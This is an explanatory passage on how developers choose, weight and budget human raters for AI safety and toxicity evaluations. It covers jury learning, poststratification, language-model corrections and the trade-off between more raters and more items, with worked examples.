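A program can try to identify which group a text targets and estimate that group's reaction without new ratings. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) trained one model to identify the groups a text might harm and another to predict individual raters' scores from the text, the rater's demographics and the rater's survey answers about online experiences. Averaging the predicted scores for raters in the targeted group estimates that group's opinion, which a developer can compare with the majority's.

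On the Kumar data, this reduced the average error in predicting the targeted group's rating from 0.76 to 0.59 points on a five-point scale, or 22 per cent. But the system predicts the wrong people's reactions when the first model misidentifies the targeted group. In a check of 100 comments, that model identified exactly the right groups for only 58, and at least partly the right ones for 81.

Fleisig and colleagues present their method as a way to protect privacy, because it doesn't need a code linking each rater to their ratings. But fewer than 9 per cent of the combinations of demographics and survey answers belonged to more than one rater, so a profile is almost as identifying as a code. If the same people appeared in training and testing, the model may also have used their profiles to identify them, as probably happened in some of the experiments described earlier.

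### Choosing a jury after collecting the ratings

Developers who already have individual ratings can change whose opinions count without recruiting more raters. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the developer specifies the composition of a jury, such as six women and six men divided equally among four ethnic groups. A model predicts how every rater in the training data would judge a new comment. The system draws raters who match this composition, averages their predicted votes, and repeats this with other juries of the same composition. The verdict is the median of these averages. The system can also find the smallest change in composition that would reverse the verdict.

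In the 2022 evaluation, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxicity. The share of non-White members in their juries was 2.9 times the share in the training data, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. The system's classifications changed on 14 per cent of comments. This figure may overstate the effect of jury composition if the comparison was with an ordinary model trained on combined labels, because the jury system also predicts ratings differently. Comparing the moderators' juries with randomly drawn ones, using the same prediction model, would isolate that effect.

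Later systems developed parts of this idea. Fleisig and colleagues' method effectively chooses the jury automatically, based on whom the comment targets. DEM-MoE predicted individual toxicity ratings more accurately than Jury Learning did.

Jury Learning can represent both group and individual differences, because it models each rater separately and draws different members of a group for each jury. Once the model exists, changing the jury takes almost no extra work. But the jurors can only be people who rated the training data. If a developer gives many more seats to the few non-binary raters in a data set, the model fills those seats with imperfect predictions of the same few people's opinions.

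### Weighting groups to match the population

Pollsters often correct an unbalanced sample by multilevel regression with poststratification. The regression estimates the average answer in each demographic group, and poststratification weights those estimates by the groups' shares of the population. Applied to raters, the method has three steps:

1. Fit a multilevel model to the ratings, with terms for the raters' recorded attributes.
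2. Use the model to estimate the answer for every combination of attributes, or cell.
3. Multiply each cell's estimate by its share of the population and add up the results.

In the invented example below, 100 people judge one chatbot reply. The panel has too few older people, and especially too few older men.

| Cell | Raters | Said "unsafe" | Model's estimate | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
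| Younger women | 40 | 50% | 52% | 20% |
| Younger men | 40 | 35% | 42% | 20% |
| Older women | 16 | 75% | 64% | 32% |
| Older men | 4 | 100% | 63% | 28% |

Half of the panel said "unsafe". Weighting each cell's raw percentage by its population share would give 69 per cent, but four older men who all happened to say "unsafe" would carry more than a quarter of the weight. The multilevel model moves each cell's percentage towards an overall average, which in this example is 55 per cent and counts as much as 20 raters. For older men, the estimate is (4 × 100 + 20 × 55)/24, or about 63 per cent. The weighted total is then 57 per cent. In practice, the model estimates both the average and its weight from the data, and terms for age and gender would also let it use the answers of older women and younger men to estimate the figure for older men.

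Poststratification adjusts for average differences between groups and needs no extra ratings. It requires each rater's attributes and reliable population figures for each combination of those attributes. The developer also has to decide whether the relevant population is a country or a product's users.

The method is less reliable when a cell is empty, because the model then estimates that cell's answer from other people's answers. In D3CODE, women were harsher than men in the English-speaking zone but milder in the Confucian zone. If a panel had no women from the Confucian zone, a model with a single gender effect, learned mostly from English-speaking raters, would wrongly predict that those women were harsher than the men there.

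Like a quota, poststratification can't correct for unmeasured differences between the people who take part and the rest of their group. Adding politics or religion to the model may help, but only if the developer knows how common each answer is in the population.

There is little direct evidence on how well weighting works for rater panels. In *Demographic Pluralism*, population weights slightly worsened the predictions, but the answers being predicted came from a language model, so results with real raters could differ.

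### Correcting a language model with a few human ratings

Small groups need many human ratings for a precise average. The method by Mehrotra and colleagues tries to reduce this cost by combining a small number of human ratings with a language model's ratings of every item. In its simplest form, the estimate for a group is

group mean = (1/n) × Σ [m_i + (s_i/π_i) × (h_i − m_i)]

where m_i is the language model's rating and h_i is the human rating. The term s_i is 1 if the researchers collected that human rating and 0 if they didn't, and π_i was the chance of collecting it. If the language model's average for older raters is 2.1 and the older people sampled rate 0.4 points lower, the estimate is 1.7. A rating with a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times in the correction, because it also stands for three similar ratings that nobody collected.

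The method first samples human ratings at random. It then identifies the demographic groups for which the language model makes the largest errors and collects more ratings from those groups. Mehrotra and colleagues tested this on 1,000 offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, using 200 of them as the human sample. The table shows the average error in the estimated group means, in percentage points.

| Method | All age groups | Aged 50 or older |
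|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with a demographic persona | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.2 with a few examples | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| Correction with a uniform human sample | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Correction with extra ratings from difficult groups | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Correcting the language model produced nearly all the improvement. The extra ratings from difficult groups made little difference for older raters and increased the average error. On politeness, they reduced the error for older raters more, from 13.6 to 11.2 points, but the average error again rose slightly. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore recommend their sampling method only for groups that language models represent poorly.

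The main comparison leaves out a plain average of the same 200 human ratings, which would show how much the language model contributed. The researchers also treated the average of all 1,000 ratings as the correct answer, so the errors measure how closely estimates based on 200 ratings match that average, not how well the raters represent older Americans. If the few older raters in POPQUORN are unusually strict, the corrected estimate will be too high as well.

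### Recruiting by attitudes or earlier ratings

Attitudes closely related to an item's subject can predict ratings much better than demographics do, so a developer might recruit raters by attitude instead. In practice, it is hard to decide what share of raters should hold each attitude. A census gives the share of women in a country, but not the share of people who think online toxicity is a problem. Even with a good survey, the developer would have to decide whether people who deny that racism exists should fill their full share of a panel rating racist posts.

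Fleisig and colleagues suggest that a few questions may be enough to predict ratings. A model given only a rater's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem had an average error of 0.79 points, the same as a model given all the demographics. They also suggest prioritizing attributes such as race when a fully representative panel isn't feasible.

The results for single attributes give little support to that suggestion. The error was 0.88 with race alone and 0.87 with the opinion question alone, compared with 0.88 for the text without any information about the rater. With gender or political leaning alone, it rose to 1.0. These differences may reflect how well each model trained more than which attributes matter.

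Another option is to ask every candidate to rate the same 20 items first and use the answers to estimate each one's strictness. With the invented variances from earlier (0.4 for strictness and 0.6 for the residual), a panel of 100 that matched the pool's distribution of estimated strictness would be about as precise as 159 people drawn at random from it. By comparison, demographic stratification in the DIVE example made 100 raters about as precise as 102 drawn at random.

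This addresses the largest known individual difference directly, but it requires 20 ratings from every candidate, including those the developer doesn't choose. It makes sense mainly when the same pool will work on many projects.

### More raters or more items?

With a fixed budget, a developer can collect many ratings of a few items or a few ratings of many items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Forest vs Tree* by simulating two AI models, one that gives answers with the same distribution as human ratings and one that gives slightly distorted answers. They then asked how many human ratings it takes to show reliably that the first model is better.

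Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the customary three to five raters per item are often too few. For each of the five sets of ratings they tried, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure of performance, usually with more than ten raters per item. They recommend more items if the aim is to match the majority vote, and more raters per item if the aim is to capture the range of opinions.

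In simulations with 1,000 items, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that one measure required at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings. The required number depends on how similar the two AI models are, so 1,000 ratings isn't a general rule. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating each document once gives more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. That comparison doesn't show whether ten or more ratings per document would be better for measuring disagreement.

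*Forest vs Tree* also treated ratings of different items as independent, although one strict person may have rated many of them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) therefore kept each rater's answers together when they resampled the data. In the Kumar data, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed to compare models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. When models were compared by a measure of the spread of opinion, the number needed rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of raters per comment rose from 9 to 20.

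The larger budgets are expected if each person's strictness affects many of their ratings. The exact numbers of raters are less certain because the Kumar data have only five ratings per comment, so a simulated panel of 20 has to include the same people several times.

A budget of 1,000 ratings with 100 raters per item, which was the best design for some measures on DICES, covers only ten conversations. Ten conversations can be enough in a simulation that distorts answers at random across all of them. A real model might fail only on coded slurs or questions about weapons, and a sample of ten could miss those failures.

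Developers also have to decide how many items each person should rate. For estimating a group's average over many items, the most economical number is

m = √[(cost of recruiting a rater / cost of one rating) × (residual variance / rater variance)]

If recruiting and screening a rater costs as much as 20 ratings, the best number of ratings per person is about five using the invented variances and about seven using those from DIVE. Raters in DIVE judged about 50 images each, which is useful for studying individuals but an expensive way to estimate what a group thinks.

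Wan and colleagues propose using predicted disagreement to decide how many raters a text needs and from which groups. Their program replaces the real raters' gender and ethnicity with each of 28 invented combinations. They attribute the disagreement to the choice of raters if the prediction changes a lot, and to the text if it stays about the same. But predictions for combinations that are rare in the training data may be little better than guesses. The developer also needs ratings of similar texts before the method can save money, as with triage for culturally sensitive items.

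### Different purposes, different panels

Suppose a group makes up a tenth of the population, and a joke about the group would offend 70 per cent of its members and 30 per cent of everyone else, or 34 per cent of the whole population. The right way to choose raters depends on how the developer wants to use their ratings.

| Purpose | Suitable raters | What to do with the ratings | Result for the joke |
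|---|---|---|---|
| One overall safety verdict | A broad sample, with few items per person | Weight them to match the population | Acceptable by majority vote |
| Protecting the targeted group | Mostly members of that group | Report the group's answer separately | Unsafe |
| A model adapted to individuals | The users themselves | Learn each person's preferences | Hidden from about a third of users |

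A panel with equal numbers of in-group and out-group raters would need weighting to give an overall verdict, because about half the panel would object to the joke, compared with about a third of the population.

To protect the targeted group, the developer needs enough raters from that group to identify its majority view. For this joke, eleven randomly chosen members would do so about 92 per cent of the time. The developer must also decide how much weight to give that view when most other people disagree. Fleisig and colleagues argue that people harmed by a statement are usually best placed to judge it, but acknowledge that this is a normative position that not everyone shares.

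A user's own earlier ratings are much more useful for a personal filter than ratings from a panel of demographically similar people. However, personal settings only suit decisions that can differ between users, such as whether to hide a joke. A developer needs one rule for all users on whether a chatbot should give instructions for a weapon.
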